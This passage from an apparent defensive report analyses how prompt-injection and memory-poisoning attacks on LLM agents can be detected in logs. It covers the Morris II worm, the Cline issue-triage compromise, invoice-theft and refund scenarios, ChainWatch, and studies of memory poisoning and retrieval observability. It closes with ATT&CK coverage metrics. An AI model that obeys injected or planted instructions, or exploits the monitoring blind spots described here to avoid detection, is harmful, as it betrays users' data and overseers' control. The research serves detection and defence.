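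Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, users or applications. The Morris II worm, a research demonstration from March 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious text into outgoing messages, where other assistants could read it. The sender's mail log would contain the message, but the evidence that a second assistant obeyed it might be in another company's logs. Even inside one company, a defender has to link the records of both agents. If a compromised support agent sends a request to a billing agent, the billing agent may log it only as a valid request from a trusted agent.

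Actions on objective are the harm the attacker wanted, such as stolen data, an unauthorised payment or malicious code. They are often the easiest stage to observe, because companies keep records of email and payments for ordinary business reasons. Exceptions include the Git backdoor that AgentSpy missed.

The table shows which stages of an attack can be observed in the invented support deployment. A stage is marked "observable" if records the company would keep anyway contain a trace of it, even if no rule would recognise that trace as an attack.

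| Stage | Attacks that include it (of 36) | Verdict | Where a trace could be | Why it may look normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Not counted | Not observable by the defender | The attacker's machines; sometimes public records | People read and copy public material all the time |
| Initial access | 36 | Observable | Ticket system; trajectory with message content | Honest tickets also contain requests |
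| Privilege escalation | 33 | Observable only with certain logs | Trajectory with readable reasoning | The account and permissions do not change |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | Observable only with certain logs | Trajectory or gateway, if the agent makes a call | Agents list folders and read files in ordinary work |
| Persistence | 17 | Observable only with certain logs | Records of memory writes and retrieved passages | Agents save notes and consult old tickets |
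| Command and control | 2 | Observable only with certain logs | Network log together with the fetched text | Agents return to popular sites |
| Lateral movement | 11 | Observable only with certain logs | Linked records from both agents | Agents pass requests to one another |
| Actions on objective | 36 | Observable | Mail, payment or cloud log | The agent uses a permitted tool |

### The first possible alert

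The time of compromise and the time of first evidence can differ. Suppose the injected ticket reaches the support company at 10:41 a.m. (the times in this example are invented).

| Time | Event | Record | Is an alert possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | The attacker writes and tests the text | None that the company holds | No |
| 10:41:00 | The ticket arrives | Ticket system | **Yes, from the wording alone. This is the first possible alert.** |
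| 10:42:00 | The agent reads the ticket and adopts the instruction | Trajectory, if it keeps content | Only from the text or the reasoning. This is the moment of compromise. |
| 10:42:10 | The agent requests another customer's invoice | Trajectory; gateway | Yes, from the agent's behaviour |
| 10:42:20 | The agent sends the email | Mail server's log | Yes, but it prevents the theft only if the server holds the message |

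The first evidence here appears a minute before the compromise, but it is weak because the company can't yet know whether the agent will obey. The request for the invoice is a better basis for an alert, since a ticket from one customer seldom requires another customer's documents. A rule based on that request needs data on which customer opened the ticket and which customer the invoice belongs to. If the company has only the mail log, the earliest it can detect the attack is 10:42:20.

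In other attacks, the evidence comes after the compromise. In the delayed version of the invoice theft, which uses the agent's memory, the agent would send the email a week later, in a session with no suspicious ticket. An analyst who examined only that session would date the compromise a week too late.

Liu and colleagues recorded a similar delay within a single run of a refund-checking agent. A tool response contained a false note that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records and accepted the note. Three steps after the note entered its context, the agent issued another refund of $3,612.59. It then listed the refund in an otherwise complete report.

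That run was one of 479 successful attacks that Liu and colleagues collected against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 417 (87%) took at least three steps, and in 387 (81%) the agent still completed its original task in full. The researchers kept only attacks that succeeded in at least two steps while the main work continued, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks work. But they show that a finished task is poor evidence that an agent was safe.

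In the attack on Cline, the delay lasted weeks. Cline used an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that anyone could post on its public project page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the researcher Adnan Khan privately warned the company on 1 January 2026 that injected text could take control of this agent. Bargury dates the attacker's injected issue to 28 January. The attacker closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error".

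*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, which Khan noticed while checking the project from outside. Khan published the weakness on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline tried to revoke its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token, and on 17 February someone used the exposed one to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. The harm was small because the extra program that the unauthorised version installed was legitimate.

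Cline responded eight hours after the unauthorised release, but by then the attacker had had 20 days since the injected issue appeared. Evidence existed throughout that period, first in the text of the issue and then in the failed builds. Khan was not certain that the attacker had entered through the issue-sorting agent, but Bargury, who recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity, had high confidence in that route.

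The case also shows the danger of looking only for the final stage. By 11 February Cline had audited its published releases and found no unauthorised versions. The attacker had not yet published one, but could still use the stolen token.

### Harmless calls in a suspicious order

ChainWatch, the gateway that Narayan and colleagues propose for attacks in which no single call looks wrong, would assign each tool call to one of six stages:

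1. **Reconnaissance:** The session explores the available tools.
2. **Trust building:** The calls look ordinary and involve little sensitive data.
3. **Injection:** A tool's response or description contains instructions.
4. **Escalation:** The session moves from reading to writing, or to more sensitive data.
5. **Lateral movement:** The calls cross between servers or change another agent's configuration.
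6. **Exfiltration:** The session reads data and then sends it out.

Each call would become a list of 20 numbers. Five describe the type of tool, one the sensitivity of the arguments, four the flow of data, three the timing, and seven the tool's output, including signs of tampering. A hidden Markov model would then use the series of observed calls to infer the series of attack stages, which can't be observed directly.

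The model uses three sets of probabilities. The first, π(s), is the chance that a session starts in stage s. The second, A(s, t), is the chance that stage t follows stage s. The third, B(s, v), describes how likely stage s is to produce a call with features v. For calls v₁ to vₙ and a possible series of stages s₁ to sₙ, the model multiplies them:

π(s₁)B(s₁, v₁) × A(s₁, s₂)B(s₂, v₂) × … × A(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)B(sₙ, vₙ)

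The series with the largest product is the best explanation of the calls.

The model's label for a call depends on the call before it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that reading a customer's file has a likelihood of 0.5 in the trust-building stage and 0.4 in the escalation stage. After a trust-building call, suppose the next stage is trust building with probability 0.8 and escalation with probability 0.05. Multiplying gives 0.40 for trust building and 0.02 for escalation, so the model labels the read as trust building. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6 after an injection call, the products are 0.05 and 0.24, and the model labels the same read as escalation.

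Five rules would then examine the stages in a window of ten calls. One raises a warning when a session jumps forward by two stages or more. Another blocks a call that sends out data soon after a late-stage read. In the banking example, the balance check is stage 1, the list of payees stage 2, the new payee stage 4 and the transfer stage 6. Narayan and colleagues say the jump from stage 2 to stage 4 would raise a warning and the transfer would raise a critical alert.

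ChainWatch is an untested design. Nobody has estimated its transition probabilities from real sessions, and Narayan and colleagues chose the feature values in their scenarios for illustration. Two of their scenarios also don't quite follow their own rules. In the banking example, the rule behind the critical alert requires a late-stage read, but both reads come in the first two stages, and the late-stage call before the transfer is a write. In another scenario, they report a critical alert, but the only rule they cite raises warnings.

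An honest customer who pays someone new could also produce the same four calls in the same order. The gateway would need the customer's request to distinguish this from an attack, and tool traffic usually doesn't include it. The model has no state for harmless work, so it must assign every call in an honest session to some stage of an attack. It would presumably label most of them as trust building, but only a test on ordinary traffic could show how many false alarms remain. The ten-call window would also be too short to include both an instruction saved to memory and a theft the following week.

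*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests several other detectors that examine whole sessions. They were trained on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, then tested on tasks they had not seen. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored about 0.64, while one that used the content of arguments and responses scored 0.891. A defender whose logs omit content would therefore find it much harder to tell attacked sessions from harmless ones.

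Order mattered less in this test. The best detector pooled the content of all the calls, discarding their order, and scored 0.975, outperforming models that used the links between calls. This doesn't refute the idea behind ChainWatch, because these attacks altered the inputs or outputs of tools and didn't rely on chains of harmless calls. The scores may also be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models but the attacks targeted only one, so the detectors may have learned some of that model's traits. Zavrak's detectors also classify a session only after it ends, when the invoice would already have been sent.

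False alarms are a further obstacle. Zavrak notes that the detector in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection* wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

Liu and colleagues tested a method that could act earlier. Before an agent sends a message, changes a file or does anything else with lasting effects, a second model reviews the session so far. It traces each part of the action, such as the recipient or amount, to the text that supplied it and the text that led the agent to choose it. In the refund case, copying an amount from the tool's response could be legitimate, but using the false note as grounds for a payment was not. The method blocks an action if text that an attacker could have written influenced it without justification.

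With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, the method caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of other actions by Claude Code and 7.7% by Codex. In 87.5% of the attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of the Codex runs, the first action it blocked was part of the attack. These results come from recorded sessions, so they don't show what an agent would do after a block. They also don't cover attacks aimed at the reviewer.

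Harmless Claude Code runs in the test contained an average of 2.6 actions that needed review. At a 6% error rate, that is about one false block in every six runs. If the support agent took as many such actions in each of its 10,000 monthly sessions, the company would face nearly 1,600 false blocks a month.

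## Memory poisoning: a measured limit on what logs can reveal

In the delayed version of the invoice theft, the hypothetical support agent reads a malicious ticket in one session and emails the invoice in another. This is an example of memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an agent to save false information or malicious instructions that it acts on later. A monitoring team can link the two sessions if it has a record of what the agent read from memory.

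An agent can also make text more dangerous by dropping details when it saves it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF containing an attacker's payment instruction, supposedly valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the account details as a supplier preference but omits the date, and in July it pays an invoice into the wrong account.

Chen and colleagues ran 310 test cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, the agent retrieved it in a later task in 76.1%, and it caused the intended harm in 50.3%. Most of the drop after storage came between retrieving the content and adopting it, so retrieval is a warning sign but not proof of harm. The tests began with the malicious content already in front of the agent, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often real attackers succeed.

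### Two routes from memory to the model

An agent can fetch a memory by making a tool call, such as a search for facts about a customer. The harness logs that call like any other. The framework can also search the memory before the model starts work and insert the results into the prompt. The model then makes no tool call, so a log of tool calls doesn't show that anything came from memory.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used automatic insertion to compare five open-source memory systems. They planted one malicious instruction in a tool's response, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. Four of the five systems stored some version of the instruction in at least 97% of runs. The share of later sessions that retrieved it ranged from 33% for Graphiti to 90% for A-MEM.

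The instruction also spread. In 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved it, depending on the system, at least one copy came from an entry that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack. An analyst who deletes only the first malicious entry may therefore leave others behind.

### Why a theft should leave a retrieval in the log

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examines what a log of tool calls can reveal about such attacks. "Retrieval observability" is Leong's term for whether reading memory produces a logged tool call. Suppose an attacker has planted a rule in memory that tells the agent to send its reports to an outside address. The argument has four steps:

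1. The agent cannot send the report to that address without knowing it.
2. The address is available only in memory.
3. The agent can read memory only through a logged tool call.
4. Every successful theft must therefore show a retrieval before the email.

If the framework puts the rule into the prompt, the third step is false and the agent can send the report without a logged retrieval. A defender can rely on the pattern only if every route from the stored text to the harmful action passes through a logged retrieval, because an attacker can use any unlogged route to avoid it.

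Leong concedes that this conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. It also concerns only the order of events. The log records a lookup and then an email, but it doesn't show whether the lookup's result was used in the email. In one experiment, the framework had already supplied the attacker's address. The agent still looked up memory before sending the email in 12 of 40 successful thefts, mostly for unrelated facts, so those logs contained the pattern by coincidence.

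### Testing the argument

Leong tested the argument on simulated agents with memory and email tools. Each agent's memory held a planted rule with an attacker's address, and the agent then received an office task. In most experiments, a theft counted as successful if the agent emailed anyone outside a permitted list, but in two it counted if the agent shared a document. Some agents looked up memories by an exact name, and others searched by meaning.

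| Memory lookup | Channel | Model | Eligible thefts | Thefts without a prior retrieval | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | Email | GPT-4.1 | 28 | 0 | 21.5% |
| Exact name | Email | GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 21.5% |
| Exact name | Email | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 0 | 24.3% |
| Exact name | Email | Qwen2.5 32B | 24 | 0 | 35.4% |
| Search by meaning | Email | GPT-4.1 | 33 | 0 | 21.5% |
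| Search by meaning | Email | GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 22.8% |
| Exact name | Shared document | GPT-4.1 | 50 | 0 | 12.1% |
| Exact name | Shared document | GPT-4o | 62 | 0 | 10.4% |

Leong found no exceptions among the 289 eligible successes, which covered 87 distinct configurations of details such as the task, its wording and the stored facts. Several prompts included instructions to check the agent's memory, which makes the result less surprising.

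The last column shows how high the true exception rate could plausibly be. Leong had registered a target of 10% or less, and none of the eight sets of results met it. Runs that repeat a configuration tend to end the same way, so Leong calculated the bounds from the number of configurations, not runs. A set with no exceptions needs at least 35 configurations to meet the target, and the largest had 33. Pooling the two document-sharing sets gives 35 configurations and a bound of 9.9%, but Leong does not count this as a pass because the plan set the target for each model separately.

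### The same attack with and without logged retrieval

Leong also compared the two routes within one attack. MINJA, published by other researchers in 2025, uses ordinary queries to plant malicious records, which the framework later shows to the agent as examples of past work. Leong built a version for GPT-4.1 in which a past example included the attacker's address. Some agents retrieved the examples by calling a search tool, while others had them in the prompt already. A logged tool call returned the attacker's address before the theft in all 80 successful attacks on agents that used the search tool, and in none of the 141 on agents that had the examples in the prompt.

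The design made both results likely, so the contrast between them is only weakly informative. When the framework supplied the examples, the agent's own memory tool started with an empty store. The pattern could appear only if the agent saved the address itself and then looked it up, which it never did in those 141 thefts. The agents with the search tool also received a hint to use it, although Leong's plan required identical prompts. The hint can't explain the zero result, but it made the 80 of 80 result easier to achieve.

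This comparison also missed its registered conditions. Each side needed successful thefts in at least ten configurations, and the side without logged retrieval had nine. The plan also required an upper bound of 20% or less on that side, but the bound was 29.9%. Meeting that limit would have taken 16 configurations, and the experiment had only 12 distinct ones, so no outcome could have passed. Leong therefore treats the comparison as directional evidence, not confirmation.

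The shortage of configurations arose because the malicious example's effect depended heavily on the task, even though the framework inserted it in every run. GPT-4.1 followed the example in all 60 runs that involved a meeting follow-up and in none of the 60 that involved a compliance report. A test that used only one kind of task could therefore suggest that the attack always works or that it never does.

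Leong had earlier suggested that agents skip the lookup when the address is already in front of them. Two later experiments refuted this. The attacker's rule was always in the prompt, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro also retrieved it from memory in all 108 runs where the store held a copy, and in none of the 108 where it did not. GPT-4.1 produced the same counts, although in 140 of its 324 runs it is unclear from the log whether the lookup result arrived before the agent chose to write the email. The prompts asked both models to consult memory, so the finding may not hold for tasks that never mention memory. But it does mean that the 0 of 141 reflects where the payload was stored, not how often agents choose to skip a lookup.

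### When the agent saves the payload itself

An attack can leave other evidence even if the logs don't record its retrieval. Leong examined 28 thefts in which the framework had supplied the address and the agent had looked nothing up. In 24 of them, the agent had called a tool to save something to memory before it sent the email. Leong repeated the experiment and logged the saved text, which was the attacker's payload in all 37 thefts that included a save.

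A rule that looks for a save followed by an email would thus catch many of these thefts, but it also matched 22 of 33 harmless sessions (67%). In another experiment, the agent had no logged tool for reading or writing memory, and the rule caught none of the 53 thefts.

### Why a visible pattern makes a poor alarm

Where retrieval is logged, the simplest detector raises an alert whenever an agent reads a memory and then sends an email. On 2,520 sessions from Leong's earlier work, this rule caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful thefts, a recall of 98%, and flagged only 40 of the other 601 sessions. The test included no ordinary traffic, since those 601 sessions also had poisoned memories and ended without a theft because a defence worked or the model refused.

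Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions across 13 models. The agent had to use relevant facts from memory, such as a deadline, and email a status update to its team. The pattern appeared in 24.7% of sessions when consulting memory was optional and in 57.6% when it was mandatory. A trained classifier with 19 features did no better, because it flagged every harmless session that contained the pattern.

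The precision formula from the first section shows what these rates mean for an analyst. Take a recall of 98% and suppose that 1% of sessions are attacks. With the lower false-positive rate:

precision = (0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) = 0.0098 / 0.2543 ≈ 3.9%

With the higher one:

precision = (0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.576 × 0.99) = 0.0098 / 0.5800 ≈ 1.7%

So about 4% or 2% of alerts would be real. The 4% is Leong's published figure of at most 3.85%, rounded, and means about 25 false alarms for each real alert. In the invented support deployment, with ten attacks among 10,000 monthly sessions, analysts would receive about ten real alerts and between 2,500 and 5,800 false ones.

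The 3.85% ceiling could be higher or lower in other deployments. A quarter of the harmless sessions began with an empty memory, and none of those produced the pattern. Excluding them raises the false-positive rates to 33% and 77% and lowers precision to about 3% and 1%. But the test tasks called for memory, and an agent that seldom needs it would cause fewer false alarms.

The false-positive rate also depends on the model and the memory tool. It was 76–100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never looked up a fact before sending an email. But when GPT-4.1 had a tool that searched by meaning, it used the tool before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A company would have to measure the rate on its own agents, and again after replacing the memory tool.

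An analyst also can't tell from the pattern whether an attack worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini each retrieved the attacker's rule in all 20 runs but never sent anything to the attacker. An alert in those sessions could help an analyst find a poisoned memory, but it would not be evidence of theft.

### The recipient check and the withdrawn recommendation

The previous version of Leong's paper recommended using the pattern as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation. The combination seemed to work perfectly only because every harmless email in the test had gone to a colleague.

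Leong therefore gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 harmless tasks that involved writing to clients, suppliers or auditors, and the agents sent 129 of the emails. A check for outside recipients flags all 129 by definition. A check that required both the pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 58, or 45%. A company whose agents write mostly to colleagues would have a lower overall rate, but the invented support agent writes almost entirely to outsiders.

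The rule suggested earlier, which compares the recipient with the customer on the ticket, would be narrower. Leong did not test any rule of this kind, and concludes only that a useful second stage would have to examine the task's content or purpose.

The current version of the paper withdraws the recommendation, every claim to have met the 10% bound, and an evaluation on newer models that nobody can regenerate from the released files. These corrections make the remaining claims easier to trust, but the work still comes from one author, who also produced the classifier's training data. Leong describes replication by another laboratory as an open task, and none appears to have been published. Replication matters much more for the false-positive rates, which come from one set of simulated office tasks, than for the argument about logged retrieval, whose steps a reader can check.

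### Logging what the framework retrieves

The framework can supply the missing pattern by recording each memory retrieval as a separate event. OpenTelemetry's conventions already define event types for this, so a company may be able to do it with existing software.

The new records would not make the simple rule useful. If the framework searches memory at the start of every session, every session that sends an email will contain a retrieval followed by an email. The false-positive rate would approach 100%, and precision would fall to roughly the share of sessions that are attacks. The records become useful when they identify which entry the framework retrieved, what it contained and which session wrote it. A rule for the invented support agent could then alert when the agent emails an address that first appeared in another customer's ticket. Nobody has measured how well such a rule would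 work.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a retrieval log shows which memories matched, but not whether the model received them as evidence, preferences or instructions. The assembled prompt does show this, so a defender needs to log it as well. The prompt also includes memory that no search retrieves, such as the "core memory" that the system Letta supplies in every session.

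Even with both records, an analyst would have to check what the agent did, because retrieved instructions often have no effect. Yang and colleagues tested malicious text that they had not tuned to each system. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved the text, and in 14% for a system called Mem0. Leong adds that logging retrieval creates a new store of sensitive data, so a company must set access rules and retention limits for it.

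### Detectors that examine the memories

Leong's limit applies only to detectors that read tool-call logs. Other work from 2026 examines the stored text, its origin or the model's internal activity, but each of these approaches also has gaps.

One approach screens text before the agent saves it. Defences against prompt injection can be used for this, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that they cover memory poisoning only partly. A false fact need not look like an instruction. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues that telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information beyond the text itself. The invented support agent, for instance, could not tell from a ticket alone whether a customer's accountant really has a new address. *MemPoison* (2026) found that screening entries before they are saved is much less effective against subtler attacks, such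 as entries that do harm only in combination or have no effect until a later trigger.

Cryptographic signatures can prove which authorised writer created a memory entry, but they don't help when an attacker gets that writer to save something false. In tests with forged accounts of the agent's earlier reasoning, *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) measured attack success rates of 99–100% with signed entries, the same as with no defence.

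Anomaly detectors look for memories that differ from the rest, and their reported results vary widely. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that combined defences caught every attack in its tests with no false alarms. *MAFIA* (2026) tested a different detector, A-MemGuard, which has a language model reason from each retrieved record and flags records whose reasoning conflicts with the others. In three of the paper's nine test settings, A-MemGuard flagged 59–76% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, but also 40–48% of the harmless ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different detectors and attacks, but they show why a defender should ask for the false-positive rate on traffic like their own.

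Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured false alarms by running four defences on conversations that contained no attacks. A language model looking for anomalies blocked 9 of 2,250 turns. Another defence, which re-ranked memories as the agent read them, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 withheld memories found only two whose content gave a reason to withhold them. The errors did not detectably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the test could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. Because the conversations contained no attacks, the results do not show whether the defences would have caught any.

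Defenders can also look for poisoning in the model's internal activations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports on small classifiers, called probes, trained to separate poisoned inputs from ordinary ones. The best single-layer probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. When the researchers transferred probes to other models, the AUROC was 0.74–0.85 with one method of aligning the models' activations and no better than chance with another. Probes don't need a record of the retrieval, but they do need access to the activations, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually lack.

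## Why a rule's technique label does not prove coverage

One rule for memory poisoning would have caught many of the thefts in one of Leong's experiments and none in another. The usual coverage chart would count the rule the same in both cases, because the chart records only which attack the rule was meant to detect.

Most of the evidence about such charts comes from conventional security, where teams label their rules with ATT&CK techniques. The studies cover products that monitor laptops and servers, but the counting works the same way for any catalogue, including one of attacks on agents. Security companies already apply it to AI, and Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) describes a service that scores a customer's rules against both ATT&CK and its AI counterpart, ATLAS.

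### How rules become a percentage

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, describe a rule from Carbon Black, a product that monitors a company's computers. The rule raises an alert when someone uses the Windows program wevtutil.exe to clear an event log. It is labeled Indicator Removal, an ATT&CK technique that also includes other ways of destroying evidence, such as deleting files.

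A team calculates coverage by dividing the number of techniques that have at least one labelled rule by the number of techniques in the catalogue. The wevtutil rule is therefore enough to mark Indicator Removal as covered, even though it would not raise an alert if an attacker deleted a file.

A technique counts as covered once it has one rule, so more rules for it don't raise the coverage percentage. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted Windows programs, while 10–13% of techniques had only one rule in a given product. A rule can also have several technique labels. One rule from Splunk, a log-search product, had six, so it alone could add about three percentage points (6/191).

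Virkud and colleagues compared four rule sets as they stood in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques. Three came from commercial products, and the fourth was Sigma's public collection. The last column of the table counts only rules that their developers rated "high" or above.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage | Coverage with high-rated rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
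| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | Lower than 79% |

Analysts are less likely to pursue alerts from low-rated rules, so Virkud and colleagues argue that those rules inflate coverage. How much they inflate it depends on which rating is used. Splunk's risk score combines the possible damage with the developers' confidence that an alert is real. If low-rated rules are filtered out by confidence alone, Splunk's coverage falls only to 46%.

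Some labelled rules can't raise an alert. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that, on average, 13% of the rules in companies' SIEMs (systems that collect and search logs) will never fire because of faults such as missing log fields. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that the security company Conifers examined 14,652 rules at its customers and found that, in the average organisation, 47% of the rules needed attention.

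The 47% includes duplicates and rules that raise too many false alarms, so it is not the share of rules that fail to fire. Conifers has a commercial interest in finding faults, but the faults it describes are easy to check. For example, a rule may search a table that doesn't contain the events it needs, or depend on a condition that can never be true. A coverage dashboard would still list such a rule as deployed.

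The same two articles give different averages for ATT&CK coverage, 21% and 64%. The 21% is for SIEMs and is measured against every ATT&CK technique. For the 64%, Conifers also examined rules in other tools, such as email and cloud security products, and counted only the techniques relevant to each organisation. Because the measures differ, the two figures do not show that Conifers' customers were three times as well protected.

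### Techniques without a useful rule

Fifty-three of the 191 techniques (28%) had no rule in any of the three commercial products. To find out why, three of the researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each technique. The most common reason, for 21 techniques, was that the suggested detection method would work poorly. For instance, attackers may study a company's website before an attack. A defender could search the site's traffic for suspicious visits, but ordinary visitors would cause many false alarms.

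Other techniques happen where an endpoint product has no sensor. Thirteen involve systems such as cloud servers, and eight involve outside platforms, such as when an attacker learns about a company from social media. Nine depend on the applications a customer runs, which a vendor can't know in advance.

A vendor could raise its percentage by writing rules for these techniques anyway, but analysts would have to deal with the false alarms. A product with lower coverage may therefore be better. The same applies to coverage of a catalogue of attacks on agents if the catalogue includes preparation, such as testing injected text on the attacker's own machine.

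Virkud and colleagues describe many of the missing techniques as difficult, if not impossible, to turn into effective rules, but their figures suggest that "impossible" is too strong for some. The commercial products had rules for 138 techniques between them and Sigma had rules for 151, so Sigma must have had rules for at least 13 of the 53 techniques missing from the commercial products. Those rules may be noisy, since a public collection may lack uniform quality checks. The researchers also inferred from MITRE's text why the commercial rules were missing, so vendors may have had other reasons.

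### Different labels for the same activity

If labels were consistent, two products that detect the same behaviour would get credit for the same technique. Virkud and colleagues tested this by searching the rules' descriptions for named threats, such as malware, software flaws and criminal groups. They found 37 threats that appeared in the descriptions for at least two of the three commercial products.

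For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels (12.5%). For the nine threats that all three products mentioned, all three agreed on four of 141 labels (2.8%).

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a criminal group may use dozens of techniques and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. One of the nine threats, "ps1", appears to be just the file extension of PowerShell scripts, which attackers use for many purposes.

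But the products also disagreed about rules that detect nearly identical behaviour. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. The rules differed by a single command-line option, but Elastic labelled its rule with a command-and-control technique and Splunk used a data-theft technique. Both labels are reasonable, because the same lookups can serve either purpose.

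If coverage depended on this rule alone, a company that replaced Elastic with Splunk would lose one technique from its coverage chart and gain another, with almost no change in what it could detect. An analyst might also draw a different conclusion about the attacker's aim, depending on which product the company used.

A MITRE staff member told the researchers that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be good. That view is fair when analysts use labels to help explain an alert, which is what ATT&CK does best, but it is harder to defend when a buyer compares two products by their coverage percentages. Staff at a cyber-risk company told the researchers that customers often relied on advertised ATT&CK coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

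### One technique, many implementations

Even a working rule with an uncontroversial label may detect only one way of carrying out a technique. Evidence for this comes from tests MITRE has run on commercial endpoint products since 2018. In each round, MITRE imitates a known attacker group step by step and records what each product detects. MITRE publishes no scores or rankings, so if a vendor advertises a result of 100%, someone other than MITRE calculated it.

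In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed four rounds of these tests. They defined a technique's visibility as the share of the relevant attack steps that products recorded, whether or not an alert followed. The technique Archive Collected Data, in which an attacker compresses or encrypts files before stealing them, had perfect visibility in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 products recorded it in the 2022 round.

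Average visibility was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general. Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers can carry out one technique through entirely different procedures that each require different detection capabilities. They recommend a smaller unit of measurement, such as the implementation.

Changes in the test could also have contributed to the drop. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article, warns that MITRE has revised its metrics several times and that results from different rounds can't be compared. Visibility is probably less sensitive to such revisions than other measures, because a product only has to record the event. A change in the definition would also have affected many techniques, not just a few. Shen and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

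SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) argues that a single successful test is weak evidence that a rule covers a technique. The security company had examined five tools that list the users logged in to other machines, and found that they did so in different ways. A rule that detects one of the tools may miss the others.

### MITRE's measure of implementation coverage

In September 2026 MITRE published a method that uses a smaller unit than the technique, called an implementation. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) defines an implementation as a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, attackers often create a scheduled task so that Windows runs their program at a chosen time. They can do this with PowerShell, the command-line program schtasks.exe or an XML task definition, or by editing the Windows registry directly. The result may be the same, but each implementation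 leaves different traces.

Implementation coverage is the share of a technique's known implementations that the rules can detect. In Feffer's example, the rules detect two of a technique's eight implementations, so implementation coverage is 25%, but a heat map would show the technique in green, as covered.

Technique coverage can be higher than implementation coverage. Suppose a catalogue contains ten techniques with eight implementations each, and a team can detect two implementations of every technique. The team's technique coverage would be 100%, but it could detect only 20 of the 80 implementations.

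To list the implementations, MITRE combined the examples in ATT&CK with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests. A language model broke this material into the steps and system interactions each implementation requires.

The method also scores the quality of each signal that a rule relies on. Robustness measures how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid. An earlier version, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), ranks signals on five levels:

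1. short-lived values, such as a filename
2. signals from a tool that the attacker brings
3. signals from a tool already on the machine
4. signals that some implementations of the technique must produce
5. signals central to the technique itself

In this method, precision measures how well a signal separates malicious from normal activity, and it often conflicts with robustness. A rule that looks for one attacker's unusual task name would rarely raise a false alarm, but the attacker could evade it by choosing another name. A rule that flags every new scheduled task would be much harder to evade, but it would also flag tasks created by legitimate software.

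In the product tests, Shen and colleagues similarly found that products recorded 95% of the attack steps that collected email, but identified only 38% of the recorded steps as malicious. Ordinary users also read and save email, so the activity was hard to recognise as an attack. A support agent that handles email all day would present the same difficulty.

Feffer's precision is a standard score assigned to a type of record, unlike the precision calculated in the first section. A standard score can't reflect how often a given company's administrators create scheduled tasks, so the company still has to measure its own false alarms.

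MITRE has automated the method in a Detection Coverage Calculator, which reads rules in the Sigma format and calculates their robustness, precision and implementation coverage. A companion case study, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* from the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone do not show the depth or quality of detection.

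Implementation coverage is imperfect too, because its denominator includes only known implementations. If researchers discovered four more ways to create a scheduled task, coverage would fall from 2/8 to 2/12 without any change in the rules. The result also depends on how finely the catalogue divides the methods.

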